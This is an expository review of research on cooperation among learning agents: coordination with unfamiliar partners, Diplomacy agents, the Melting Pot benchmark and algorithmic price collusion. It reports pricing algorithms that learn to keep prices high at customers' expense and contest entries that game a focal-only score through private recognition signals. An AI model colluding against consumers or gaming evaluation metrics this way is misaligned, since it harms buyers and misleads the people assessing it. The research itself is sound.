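### When a better model helps an exploiter

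Press and Dyson expected theory of mind to help players resist extortion, but it can also help an exploiter. In Decrypto, the clue-giver's teammate (the decoder) and opponent (the interceptor) use the same skill to understand a clue. Training with vectors raised the decoder's win rate by 4.4 percentage points and the interceptor's by 6.1.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives a clearer example. Suppose γ = 0.8 and nine in ten co-players use tit-for-tat while the rest always cooperate. An agent that must play the same sequence of moves against everyone does best by always cooperating, which earns 15 against either type. An agent that can model its co-players can defect once, cooperate in the next round while it watches the reply, and then exploit anyone who did not retaliate.

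| Co-player | Modelling agent's total | Co-player's total | Each player's total without modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 14.6 | 13.6 | 15 |
| Always cooperates | 23.4 | 2.4 | 15 |

The modelling agent averages 15.48, a gain of 0.48, while both types of co-player lose. Its model is accurate and its reasoning is sound. The unconditional cooperators had been safe only because the agent did not distinguish them from players who would retaliate.

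Similarity can be exploited too. In the repeated game with copies, an impostor could match the agent's moves until the agent began to cooperate, then defect. The agent would discover that the impostor was not a copy only after the impostor had collected the highest payoff. Modelling others helps an agent pursue its own aims. Whether that leads to cooperation depends on those aims and on how the co-player can respond.

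### Separating a model of a mind from a learned pattern

A high score in a cooperative game cannot show that an agent models minds, since better planning or a convention learned in training could produce the same score. The exploiter above shows that an agent with a low cooperation rate may still model them. Better evidence comes from pairs of situations that differ in one respect. Suppose a partner is heading for some apples, and the apples move.

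| What the tester changes | What the tester holds fixed | Prediction of the partner's next move |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the partner saw the apples move | Map, partner's path, distance to the apples | Should change |
| Whether it learned of the move by sight or by message | What the partner now believes | Should stay the same |
| What the partner wanted in earlier episodes | Current scene and the partner's beliefs | Should change |

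Holding distance fixed matters because an observer could pass a false-belief test by learning that agents ignore distant events. Blocking the partner's view with a wall would distinguish this shortcut from modelling the partner's belief. The message version tests whether the observer can apply the same belief when the partner acquires it in an unfamiliar way.

To test whether the model also improves the agent's actions, the tester should give the comparison agent the same observations, training and computing time, and measure its predictions separately from its score. The tester can then check directly whether the agent uses its estimate of the current partner by replacing it with one taken from a different partner. If the agent does use it, its actions should shift to suit that other partner, while its general skill at the game stays the same.

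## Testing trained agents with unfamiliar partners, from 2019

A more direct test, called cross-play, leaves the trained agents unchanged but pairs them with partners they did not train with. Scores often fall sharply, because agents that train together can come to depend on conventions that other agents have not learned.

Suppose two players each choose one of ten levers, and each gets 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers are identical apart from their position. In self-play, the policy settles by chance on one lever, say the fourth, and both players then choose it every time and score 1. Another training run may settle on the seventh. Two separate runs agree with probability 1/10, so independently trained pairs average 0.1. More training does not help, because each run already has a perfect score with itself.

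### Sharing a kitchen with people

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in a simplified version of Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, and deliver it for 20 points. The researchers compared agents trained in self-play, in a population of three agents, or with a model of a human player. The model was a network trained to imitate recordings of people playing together, about 16 games for each of five kitchen layouts. A second model, trained on separate recordings, stood in for people in simulated tests.

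Self-play agents did very well with their own copies but much worse with the simulated person, with whom they struggled to match a network that only imitated people. *PopGen* (2026) reports a similar gap in Overcooked, where self-play agents averaged 134 points with their training partners and 63 with unfamiliar ones. Those averages are only a rough guide because scores varied enormously between runs. In a foraging game, self-play agents did no worse with unfamiliar partners.

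Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people play all five layouts, each with one type of agent. Agents trained with the human model scored higher than self-play agents overall (p = 0.01), though by less than in simulation. The analysis left out 41 games, in many of which people had mainly watched or obstructed the agent. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

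In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one, and stood waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it acted as if everyone would move in one direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way. People learned to work around these habits, which probably explains why the gap was smaller than in simulation.

When a self-play program first plays with people, an unexpected human move does less damage in a competitive game such as Go than in a cooperative one. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the zero-sum game, the agent picks a move that guarantees it at least 3, and it gets 7 if its opponent blunders. In the shared-reward game, it picks a move that earns 8 if its partner responds well but only 1 otherwise.

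Later agents did better with people. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played in the ring-shaped kitchen with four kinds of agent. Only the agent trained on a range of conventions beat the average score people reached with an expert human partner.

### Training with relabelled copies

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, looked for a way to train agents to work with unfamiliar partners without using human data. They changed the lever game so that nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained by self-play never choose the tenth lever, because it pays less. For two agents that have not trained together, though, it is the best choice, since it is the only lever they can both single out.

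The method, other-play, uses the game's symmetries. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. If J(π¹, π²) is the expected return when the players use policies π¹ and π², self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), while other-play maximises

E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

where the average runs over all symmetries φ. A policy that picks a 1-point lever now meets a partner whose choice has been shuffled among nine levers, so it scores 1/9. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, so a policy that picks it scores 0.9. In experiments, agents trained this way scored 0.9 both in training and with strangers.

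This objective is the right one for strangers because relabelling both players in the same way changes nothing. Shuffling one player's labels is therefore equivalent to shuffling each player's labels independently, which matches the situation of two designers who cannot agree on labels beforehand. Hu and colleagues proved that if one designer uses other-play, the other can do no better than to use it too. In practice, the method adds one step to self-play by giving each player its own random relabelling at the start of each training episode.

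Hu and colleagues' main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. A player can use a turn to give a hint about the colours or numbers on a partner's cards. The team earns a point for each card it plays in the right order, up to 25, and the game ends early after three mistakes. Reordering the five colours leaves the game unchanged, so it has 5! = 120 symmetries. The researchers trained twelve agents with each method and paired them.

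| Training method | Score with own copy | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the first column do not predict those in the second. In one failed pair of self-play agents, one player hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and the other read the hint as "play your second card". Other-play removes such codes because the colour no longer has a fixed label. But training agents on an extra task unrelated to symmetry, predicting whether each card was playable, helped more than other-play when used alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that this task led agents to rely on what they knew about the cards.

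Other-play also leaves some private codes in place. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that still works however the colours are reordered. Other-play also requires the designer to know the symmetries in advance, and finding them is computationally hard. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, avoided this requirement by training agents at successive levels of reasoning. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive scores by training all the levels at once. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), the program learns the symmetries, including some that are not simple relabellings.

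Twenty members of a board-game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 with the other-play agent and used up their three mistakes in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 and used up their mistakes in 85% of games. These averages include the points a team had when it failed, whereas *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) scores such games as 0. The self-play agent was one of the better self-play agents, and averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. Playing with other runs of the same method is therefore a much easier test than playing with people.

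### What carries over when interests conflict

The lever game, Overcooked and Hanabi are common-interest games. Both players get the same reward, so neither can profit from a misunderstanding. In a social dilemma such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a low score with a stranger may mean that the players misunderstood each other or that one exploited the other.

| Policy | With its own copy | With a stranger | Who the stranger is |
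|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | Another constant defector |
| Cooperate only after a secret opening sequence | 3 | 1 | The same policy with a different sequence |
| Extort with factor 3 | 1 | 3.73 | An unconditional cooperator |

The second policy has the lever problem in a new setting. Constant defectors have no gap between their self-play and cross-play scores, yet they never cooperate, and the extortioner scores higher with a stranger than with itself. The gap therefore measures how compatible two policies are, and a test of cooperation must also include the co-player's score. Other-play protects an agent from partners who label things differently but not from those with different goals.

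### Diplomacy without messages

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They reveal their orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's attack. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they have to signal through their moves. A player with C centres scores C² divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts. The scores always add up to 1, which makes the game zero-sum, but with seven players it still rewards alliances. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the game as a test of complex sequential social dilemmas, because players depend on allies who may betray them.

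In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human data. DORA learns through a version of Nash-Q in which a neural network estimates the value of each position. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so a second network proposes a few candidates and the program searches for improvements on them.

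In a two-player version of the game, where self-play's usual guarantee holds, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck. To test it in the full seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of an agent among six copies of another, so an even share of the score was 1/7, or 14.3%. One of the agents was SearchBot, an earlier program that learned from human games.

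| Lone player | Six opponents | Lone player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, run A | DORA, run B | 7.5% |
| DORA, run B | DORA, run A | 3.2% |

Two runs of the same program could not coordinate with each other. Bakhtin and colleagues' explanation resembles the one for the lever game. An attack succeeds only if the supporting order matches it exactly, so allies have to agree on which unit attacks and where. Different choices can be stable in different groups, and an outsider with other habits fails to match. The scores are consistent with this explanation but do not show which habits clashed. Another agent, which began from human play, scored 36.3% among six SearchBots but only 3.2% among six DORAs, so an agent's apparent strength depends heavily on the other players.

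Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, responded by penalising departures from human play. Let τᵢ be a policy trained to imitate people in player i's position, and π₋ᵢ the other players' policies. Player i maximises

uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ),

where uᵢ is its expected score, KL measures how far its policy is from the human one, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The planning procedure settles on playing each action a with a probability proportional to τᵢ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's value. Suppose people choose A 90% of the time and B 10%, but B is worth 0.1 more. The agent then chooses B 11% of the time if λ = 1, 23% if λ = 0.1, and more than 99.9% if λ = 0.01.

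An agent with a single λ would have to choose between modelling people well and playing well. The new agent, Diplodocus, therefore draws λ from a range of values when it predicts what everyone will do, which allows for both careful and careless human-like players. It then picks its own move with a low λ, which keeps the move close to the best reply.

Sixty-two people took part in a tournament of 200 games. Each game had six people and one program, and the people did not know which player was the program. Each program played 50 games.

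| Program | Average score |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger penalty in training | 27% |
| Diplodocus, weaker penalty in training | 26% |
| Best reply to imitated human play | 23% |
| DORA | 13% |

The two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd. The standard errors, 3 to 4 percentage points, are too large to separate Diplodocus from the best people or from the program in the third row. A larger comparison among programs did separate Diplodocus from that program, at 28–29% against 18%. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

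The method depends on a large record of human games, and the conventions it preserves help only with partners who share them. Diplodocus still maximises its own score. It follows human conventions well enough to find allies in Diplomacy and to leave them at the right time.

### Melting Pot

Diplomacy is one game, and each of these studies chose its own test partners. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a common test from 21 games, including versions of Cleanup, the commons harvest and the prisoner's dilemma. Developers may train their agents on a game as much as they like. The test then mixes these agents, called the focal population, with background agents they have never encountered. It has about 85 scenarios, each combining a game with a background population.

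In some scenarios the focal agents are in the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar agents. In others they are in the minority and have to adapt to the majority's conventions. A third kind fills every position with copies of one focal policy, to see what happens if everyone behaves that way. The agents can respond to what they observe, but their networks no longer learn.

The score is the average reward of the focal agents only. If three focal agents earn 6, 9 and 12, their average is 9 whatever the background agents earn. Leibo and colleagues rescale this so that the worst agent tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. With a worst result of 1 and a best of 17, an average of 9 becomes 0.5. The worst agent is usually one that moves at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter" trained directly on the scenario. But exploiters are selfish, so in games such as Cleanup, where the focal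 agents need to cooperate, an exploiter's score is not the best possible.

Leibo and colleagues trained three standard algorithms, each in a selfish version and a prosocial one that shared rewards among all players. Prosocial agents did worse on average. In the stag hunt, they matched selfish agents during training but scored close to random play in the test scenarios, because they had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. In Cleanup, however, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. An agent needs to be able to cooperate and to stop cooperating, and neither reward scheme taught both. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) warns that without tests with unfamiliar partners, researchers may mistake agents' growing overfitting to one another for progress.

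### The 2023 contest

Twenty-three teams entered a contest on four of the games in 2023. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page, one aim was to build consensus on how to measure cooperation. Teams could practise on 22 scenarios, and the organisers ranked them on 51 new but similar ones. The organisers scaled scores to the range set by earlier baseline agents, so a score above 1 beat the best of those agents. The entries averaged about 1.2.

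The winning entry followed rules that its developers had written separately for each game, and it did not learn. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the methods of five leading teams, two of which used hand-written rules and three of which trained networks. The trained entries also relied heavily on their designers. One team rewarded its agents with 30 points for meeting another player while holding "cooperate" items. Another found that plain self-play worked in some games but was mostly unstable and generalised poorly, so it added shaped rewards and staged training.

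Several teams found ways for their agents to recognise one another, since only the focal agents' rewards counted. In Territory, where players claim walls by colouring them, the team Marlshmallows had its hand-written agents begin with a fixed routine of turning and firing. They treated any neighbour that did not perform the routine as an outsider, and later invaded outsiders' rooms. This deliberate private convention worked because the contest filled all the focal positions from one team's entry.

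In one Cleanup scenario, the background agents would start cleaning the river if a focal agent did. Focal agents lined up to identify each other, cleaned just enough to get the background agents to start, and then left to eat apples. This counts as success because the score is the focal agents' average reward. Leibo and colleagues had already proposed also measuring the background agents' average reward and how equally they shared it, and the contest's organisers also argue for considering more than the focal average.

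### Doubts about the score

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked whether the leading entries had the social abilities that the contest was meant to reward. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the demands it made, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues kept seven of these demands and estimated, for each entry, an ability θⱼ for each demand j and a base rate ρ that applies wherever a demand is absent. The predicted score is the product of seven factors, θⱼ for each demand the scenario makes and ρ for each one it does not.

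Suppose one entry has a base rate of 0.95 and a reciprocity of 0.5, and another has 0.85 and 0.8. In a scenario that requires only reciprocity, the model predicts 0.95⁶ × 0.5 ≈ 0.37 for the first and 0.85⁶ × 0.8 ≈ 0.30 for the second, so the first scores higher even though it is worse at reciprocity.

The real entries showed a similar pattern. High-scoring ones had markedly higher base rates, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues think the leaders plausibly gained much of their edge where cooperation brought no advantage. They acknowledge that a high base rate could also reflect general competence at the games. Their estimates depend on the organisers' yes-or-no labels, some of which apply to few scenarios, and they excluded demands that were not associated with lower scores. The analysis is stronger evidence that the ranking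 does not reflect social ability than that any particular team lacked it.

Newer studies often use Melting Pot's games without its test. *CoDreamer* (2024) leaves out the background populations and gives all the agents one shared reward, which removes the conflict of interest. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains on six of the games with its own choice of pre-trained teammates. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses one network to play ten characters and tests whether each can be identified from its behaviour. Its method identified the right character 69% of the time in Cleanup and 56% in the commons harvest, against 10% by chance. These results can't be compared with the contest's scores, so they don't show whether trained agents have become better at dealing with strangers.

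Researchers have partly shifted their attention to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports on the contest's 2024 successor, which tested language-model agents with unfamiliar partners in situations described in words. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) returns to Hanabi with such agents.

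## Simple learners that cooperate without being designed to, from 2020

Most of the agents described so far had help cooperating, such as a shaping term, simulated guilt or carefully chosen training partners. Ordinary Q-learners have no such help, and Sandholm and Crites could not get two of them to cooperate reliably in the 1990s. Economists returned to the question because firms had begun using software to set prices. Two sellers that both keep prices high are cooperating with each other in a social dilemma, but their customers pay more as a result.

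### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two firms. Each makes its product at a cost of 1 per unit and sets a price p in every period. Firm 1 then sells

q₁ = exp(8 − 4p₁) / [exp(8 − 4p₁) + exp(8 − 4p₂) + 1],

where the 1 stands for customers who buy from neither firm. If the firms met only once, both would charge about 1.47 in equilibrium. They would earn the most together by charging about 1.92. If they could choose only between these two prices, they would face a prisoner's dilemma, with these profits:

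| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.92** | 0.337, 0.337 | 0.118, 0.368 |
| **Charge 1.47** | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

Each firm in the experiment chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below 1.47 to just above 1.92. A separate Q-learner with a discount factor of 0.95 set each firm's price. Each learner based its choice on both firms' prices from the previous period, so it had 15 × 15 = 225 states and 3,375 estimates to learn, one for each price in each state. The learners chose at random at first and explored less over time. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped a session once neither learner's policy had changed for 100,000 periods.

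They measured the outcome by the profit gain,

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is the average profit per firm, πᴺ the profit in the one-shot equilibrium and πᴹ the profit when both firms charge the best joint price. Competition gives 0 and a perfect cartel gives 1. In the setting they studied most closely, the learners reached 0.85, which means a profit of about 0.32 per period instead of 0.22. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, the gain stayed between 0.7 and 0.9.

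To find out what kept prices up, the researchers waited until learning had finished and then forced one firm to cut its price for a single period. In sessions where both firms had settled at 1.78, the other firm cut its own price in the next period by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, however large the forced cut had been. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The firm forced to cut its price lost 3 to 4% of its discounted profits on average, and cuts were unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both firms charged even less than the cut price before recovering, which is consistent with punishment but would be odd if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level.

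The learners never adopted grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues explain that with so much exploration, one firm would soon cut its price by accident, and under that strategy both would then keep their prices low until further joint exploration raised them.

Collusion also weakened under the conditions where theory predicts it should. With a discount factor of 0.35, the profit gain dropped to 0.16, and learners that could not see past prices did little better than competitive firms. The coarse price grid alone could produce a gain of about 0.12. These comparisons support the punishment explanation, since punishment works only if learners remember past prices and value future profits. Adding firms weakened collusion but did not end it, with a gain of 0.64 for three firms and 0.56 for four.

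However, at the midpoint of the range of settings, the learners took 850,000 periods on average to settle, which would be about 590 days for a firm that changed its price every minute. Prices began to rise much earlier. The experiment shows what such learners eventually do, but it doesn't show how quickly real firms would get there.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations do not announce when they adopt the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from behaviour. According to a 2023 summary by two of them, Clark and Ershov, they tracked four signs of automated pricing, such as the number of price changes per day and the speed of response to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two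 signs changed abruptly within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopted the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted it. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%, but only for stations with local competitors. Better demand forecasting would also have helped stations with no competitor nearby, so this suggests weaker competition. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. Stations in fully automated markets also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with a cut of their own, while their response to price rises did not change.

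The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Assad's 2020 working paper put the average increase at 9%, and at 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted automated pricing. Nobody outside the firms knows which algorithms the stations used. If rival stations bought the same program, its supplier could have coordinated their prices by pooling their data, without any algorithm learning to collude. The petrol data therefore show that automated pricing can weaken competition, but not that Q-learners caused it.

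Clark and Ershov point out that competition law in most countries targets explicit communication between firms, which these learners do not need. They suggest regulators could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, much as Calvano and colleagues did with the forced price cut.

### Cooperation without memory

Economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by rewards and punishments, so high prices alone don't prove it. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak in which Q-learners restricted output, which kept prices up. The learners restricted output even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future, and so could not have been punishing each other.

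Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, found how simple learners come to cooperate without being designed to. A Q-learner updates only its estimate for the move it has just made, so its estimate for a move it seldom makes can stay wrong for a long time. When two learners interact, their errors become linked because each learner's payoff depends on both moves.

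Suppose two learners without memory play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each estimates an action's value from immediate payoffs alone, moving the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new payoff. Both estimates are 3.00 for cooperation and 2.90 for defection, so the learners cooperate until player 1 happens to try defection.

| Round | Moves | Player 1's estimates: C, D | Player 2's estimates: C, D |
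|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DC | 3.00, 3.11 | 2.70, 2.90 |
| 2 | DD | 3.00, 2.90 | 2.70, 2.71 |
| 3 | CD | 2.70, 2.90 | 2.70, 2.94 |
| 4 | DD | 2.70, 2.71 | 2.70, 2.75 |
| 5 | DD | 2.70, 2.54 | 2.70, 2.57 |
| 6 | CC | 2.73, 2.54 | 2.73, 2.57 |

Player 1's experiment makes defection look better to player 1 and cooperation look worse to player 2, so both soon defect. Each payoff of 1 then lowers their estimates for defection. Neither is cooperating any more, so their estimates for cooperation still reflect the time when the other player cooperated. By round 6 both prefer cooperation again, and they stay with it until the next experiment. Banchio and Mantegazza call this linkage spontaneous coupling and showed that it can keep learners cooperating most of the time, though never all of it.

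These learners cooperate because their payoff estimates are wrong. If each learner were also shown after every round what its other move would have earned, defection would score 1 or 2 points higher each time, and both would learn to defect. Banchio and Mantegazza proved that algorithms that update all their estimates at the same speed avoid the cycle. A marketplace could therefore prevent this kind of price-fixing by giving sellers enough feedback about the prices they did not choose.

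More exploration also ends it. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the co-player b. They found that memoryless cooperation survives only if the share of moves that the learners choose at random is below

1 − √(c/b).

With b = 2 and c = 1, the limit on random moves is 29%. By the paper's formula, learners that move at random 1% of the time prefer cooperation 99% of the time, and those that do so 20% of the time prefer it 83% of the time. Above 29%, only mutual defection is stable. Below the limit, mutual defection is also stable, and the learners end up cooperating only if they start with optimistic estimates.

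This may explain why memoryless sellers competed in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. They began by acting entirely at random, which would have corrected their estimates and led them to compete before exploration faded. They had little reason to stop once they were competing.

### From permanent defection to Pavlov

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that a Q-learner with one round of memory can move from permanent defection to Pavlov in strict self-play. One table of estimates controls both players, and each player looks up the last round from its own side, so CD for one is DC for the other.

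A policy is a fixed point of this process if the estimates it produces lead back to the same policy. Only three symmetric policies are fixed points when exploration is rare and the players are patient enough. A fourth, lose-shift, is not a fixed point but lies on the path to Pavlov. The columns give the player's own last move first.

| Policy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Fixed point? |
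|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | Yes |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D | Yes |
| Pavlov | C | D | D | C | Yes |
| Lose-shift | D | D | D | C | No |

Tit-for-tat is missing because a patient player does better by forgiving a defection than by retaliating, as in the earlier example with γ = 0.8.

Pavlov is a fixed point only if a single defection does not pay. With T, R and P again standing for the payoffs from lone defection, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, a defector gains T − R now and loses R − P in the next round, after which both players cooperate again. Pavlov therefore requires

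γ > (T − R)/(R − P).

With the usual payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so no discount factor is high enough. If the payoff for mutual cooperation is 4 instead of 3, the threshold falls to (5 − 4)/(4 − 1) = 1/3. As γ approaches 1, the condition becomes Sigmund's, T + P < 2R.

The path is easiest to follow with numbers. Take payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0, a discount factor of 0.6, a learning rate of 0.1 and no exploration. Both players have just defected, and the table starts with these estimates:

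| Last round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 4 | 5 |
| Both cooperated | 7 | 8 |

Defection also has the higher estimate after the two mixed outcomes, so the initial policy is always to defect.

1. **From always defect to lose-shift.** Both players defect and get 1. The estimate for defecting after mutual defection sinks from 5 towards its true value, 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. After 13 rounds it reaches 3.97, below the untouched 4 for cooperating, so both players cooperate.
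2. **From lose-shift to Pavlov.** The players still defect after mutual cooperation, so they now alternate between the two outcomes. Defecting after mutual cooperation leads straight back to mutual defection, and its estimate falls from 8 towards 5.31. After six rounds it is 6.90, below the untouched 7 for cooperating.
3. **Staying with Pavlov.** Both players now cooperate in every round, and the estimate for doing so rises towards 4/(1 − 0.6) = 10.

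Optimistic starting values make each step possible. After a long run of defection, the learner still overestimates cooperation, and it switches to cooperating once experience has lowered its estimate for defection enough. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection had started at 2, below the 2.5 that permanent defection is worth, the players would have defected forever. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation had started at 5, below 5.31, they would have alternated forever between payoffs of 4 and 1.

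A programmer can choose the starting values in a table but not in a neural network, so Bertrand and colleagues suggest first training the network against a co-player that moves at random. That co-player cooperates half the time, so the learner comes to value every state well above what it would get from mutual defection. Calvano and colleagues' sellers started similarly, with estimates calculated as if their rivals set prices at random.

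### What exploration adds to the proof

In the simplest version of the theorem, two players share a table, start from mutual defection and don't explore, so they always make the same move. The only outcomes are CC and DD, and the players stop defecting without ever having received the payoff of 5 for defecting against a cooperator. The conditions on the starting values don't depend on that payoff.

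Exploration brings back the temptation to defect, because each player explores independently. Bertrand and colleagues' second theorem covers this case. If exploration is rare, the players make few unplanned moves before the next change of policy, and if the learning rate α is small, each of those moves shifts an estimate only slightly. The learner therefore follows nearly the same path as it would without exploration. With sufficiently low exploration and a small enough α, it reaches Pavlov or lose-shift with a probability as close to 1 as desired, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α.

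The possibility of ending at lose-shift weakens the result, because two lose-shift players cooperate only every other round and, with the payoffs above, average 2.5 instead of 4. In the simulations, though, the learners usually went on to Pavlov.

Too much exploration destroys the fixed point itself, because a player that cooperates is then rewarded less reliably and punished less reliably for defecting. If each player takes its lower-rated move with probability ε, and S is the payoff for lone cooperation, Pavlov requires

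γ(1 − 2ε) [(1 − ε)(R − P) − ε(T − S)] > (1 − ε)(T − R) + ε(P − S).

For the example, this becomes 0.6(1 − 2ε)(3 − 8ε) > 1, which fails once ε exceeds about 11%. At ε = 0, the inequality reduces to the earlier condition on γ.

Bertrand and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 2,000 rounds for each of many combinations of ε and α. Cooperation was likely when both values were low, but the learners never cooperated at ε = 0.2. The game offered little temptation to defect, with payoffs of 3.8 for lone defection, 3.6 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 1.8 for lone cooperation. A defector gained 0.2 in one round and lost 1.6 in the next, so Pavlov could sustain cooperation at any discount factor above 1/8. The simulations used 0.6.

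They also tested a small neural network, which trained first against a random co-player and then against itself while its exploration rate fell from 50% to 1%. All five runs were consistent with the outcome the theorem predicts, with the network reaching Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations on average. But the network learned Pavlov through different steps from those in the proof, so the proof does not explain why it succeeded. It first learned to cooperate after the mixed outcomes, then after mutual defection and mutual cooperation, and finally learned to defect after the mixed outcomes.

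### Two learners with separate tables

Bertrand and colleagues call the assumption that both players share a table of estimates the major limitation of their analysis. Competing firms do not share one. Because any change to the table applies to both players, the assumption removes the difficulty that arises when two separate learners change their policies at about the same time.

Simulations suggest that cooperation often survives when each learner has its own estimates. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) studied such learners in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*. Bertrand and colleagues describe these learners as switching between several strategies but mostly playing Pavlov on average. A proof would have to describe how much time the learners spend in each strategy, instead of a single path to one of them.

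In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng and colleagues proved that a policy is stable for separate Q-learners if every move it prescribes is strictly the best one, given that everyone follows it. In their version of the game, Pavlov meets this requirement when γ > c/(b − c), which is the same condition as before, since T − R = c and R − P = b − c. Two separate learners will therefore stay with Pavlov once they are close to it. The result doesn't explain how they get there from mutual defection, which is also stable.

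One explanation for this cooperation is learning noise. A learner updates from a limited batch of experience, so its estimates fluctuate by chance, and a large enough fluctuation can make both players stop defecting. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so quadrupling the batch halves the noise. In a stag hunt with payoffs of 4 for joint cooperation, 2 for lone defection, 1 for joint defection and 0 for lone cooperation, learners that started out defecting switched to cooperation sooner with small batches, while those with large batches kept defecting.

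Noise does not favour cooperation in every game. The proof for the stag hunt applies only when cooperation is also the safer choice against an unpredictable partner (R + S > T + P, here 4 > 3), so it does not cover Garrido-Merchán's stag hunt, where hunting hares was safer.

### Concern for the future

Geng and colleagues applied the same stability test to other ways a move can affect later rewards. In one game, the players see only whether their shared environment is rich or degraded, not what anyone did. Any defection degrades the environment, and only mutual cooperation restores it. The thresholds below use c = 1 and b = 5, with the benefit falling to 2 when the environment is degraded.

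| Policy | Stable when γ exceeds | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger in the repeated game | c/b | 1/5 |
| Pavlov in the repeated game | c/(b − c) | 1/4 |
| Always cooperate in the changing environment | c/(b_rich − b_degraded) | 1/3 |

Grim trigger has the lowest threshold, but it becomes unstable when learners are very patient and explore little, because it cannot recover from accidents. In simulations with γ = 0.999, the learners switched from permanent defection to Pavlov instead. Unconditional cooperation is never stable in the ordinary repeated game, but it can be in the changing environment, because defectors damage their own surroundings and nobody has to retaliate.

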